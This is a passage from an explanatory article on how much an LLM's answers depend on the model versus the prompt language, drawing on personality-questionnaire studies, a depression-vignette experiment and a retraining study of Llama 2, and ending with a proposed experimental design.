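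OpenAI's models also changed between versions on a very different kind of test, a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 20 times each. On a scale from 1 to 5, extraversion fell from 3.78 in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.15 in GPT-4o, then barely changed in GPT-5. Conscientiousness hardly changed between the first two models but rose from 4.12 to 4.69 in GPT-5. The fall in extraversion and the rise in conscientiousness are each between 0.7 and 0.8 of the standard deviation among people. Agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, stayed between 4.24 and 4.27. A new version can therefore differ clearly on one trait and hardly at all on another, so the choice of trait can also determine whether the model or the language seems to matter more.

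### Personality tests in several languages

A study in *Royal Society Open Science* used a similar questionnaire to compare both models and languages. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers in China gave 60 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, in English and Chinese. They repeated each test 30 times and found that changing the language alone measurably changed the personality traits in the answers.

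The five chatbots date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current assistants. Only Le Chat also took the test in French, so its French results can't be used to separate the effect of the model from that of the language. They could reflect an effect of French on all models or something particular to Le Chat. The study, published in *Royal Society Open Science*, measured personality traits, which correspond only loosely to the values on Anthropic's axes.

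*Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, Gemini and Gemini Advanced in both English and Polish, a design that can separate differences between versions from differences between languages. But it again relied on the chatbots' descriptions of themselves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) point out that research on models' personalities has mostly used simple self-reports, with little validation against behaviour.

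It is also doubtful that human personality tests measure the same traits in a language model as in a person. *A Psychometric Critique of Big Five Testing in Large Language Models* (Zierahn, 2026) evaluates 244 models from 49 families and raises this question. If a questionnaire doesn't measure a stable trait, the percentages of its scores attributed to model and language have no clear meaning, however precise they are. The political studies are better evidence because they evaluate texts that the models wrote for a user.

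### The prompt language as a trigger

The model and the prompt language are different kinds of cause, though these comparisons treat them as competing explanations. Yang and colleagues distinguish base-rate factors, which set how common a behaviour is in a model overall, from trigger factors, which affect when it appears. They class a model's origin as a base-rate factor, because it is a proxy for undisclosed training choices, and the prompt language as a trigger factor.

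The language of a prompt affects a model's answers only because of what the model learned in training. Before pretraining, a model's parameters are random, so it would respond to a request about a bakery plan with meaningless text, whether the request was in Hindi or Russian. It learns from its training data what tends to follow a request in each language.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* varied the language of prompts given to ChatGPT-4o. The model read about a friend with signs of depression and rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist. Its average rating was 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. Since the model was the same in both conditions, the language must have triggered the difference.

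Language accounted for 35% of the variation in those ratings, excluding variation due to the friend's country, the other factor in the experiment. This share is large partly because the model answered about much the same situation every time. A test with many different situations would have more variation from other sources, so the same 9-point gap would account for a smaller share.

ChatGPT rated the friend as 1.5 points less depressed when the message was in Chinese rather than English, but 2.3 points more depressed when the friend was in China rather than the United States. The Chinese prompt therefore evidently did more than indicate that the situation was Chinese. Because the experiment didn't vary ChatGPT's training, it can't explain what the model had learned that made it respond this way.

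Waight and colleagues varied Llama 2's training and compared its answers within each language. Extra pretraining on scripted Chinese news changed the answers more in Chinese than in English, which is direct evidence that training can create or enlarge the effect of switching languages.

The photograph study supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Switching from English to Chinese raised state-aligned framing by 3.2 points in one model and by 26.3 in another. If the language had a fixed effect of its own, the increases should have been more similar.

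However, Chinese prompts had a similar effect on the odds in Chinese and non-Chinese models. Something about the language itself could be responsible, or the cause could be shared training data, since all nine models learned Chinese from text that probably overlaps in part. Tests on finished models can't separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language effect within one model can't even be traced to pretraining or post-training.

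Attributing a language effect to training has practical consequences, despite the more basic objection that this explains nothing because everything a model does depends on training. The attribution implies that a developer can change the effect without changing the language, and that results for one model may not apply to its successor. It doesn't apply when a translation changes the meaning of a question, because the translation then causes the effect.

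The distinction also affects how to read the shares in the invented example. The model's 31% measures only the difference in averages that the training of A and B produced. The 55% for language measures the part of the shift between English and Hindi that the two models have in common, which their training also produced. The interaction measures how differently they respond to the change of language. The shares therefore don't show that training explains 31% of the warmth and language the rest.

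An experiment that adds Hindi business reports to the training of one of two otherwise identical models should therefore test both models in English as well as Hindi. The quantity to measure is

change in language effect = (Hindi − English) with the added text − (Hindi − English) without it

Suppose the gap in warmth between Hindi and English is 0.6 without the added text and 0.2 with it. Adding the text would then reduce the language effect by 0.4, even though the languages of the prompts stayed the same.
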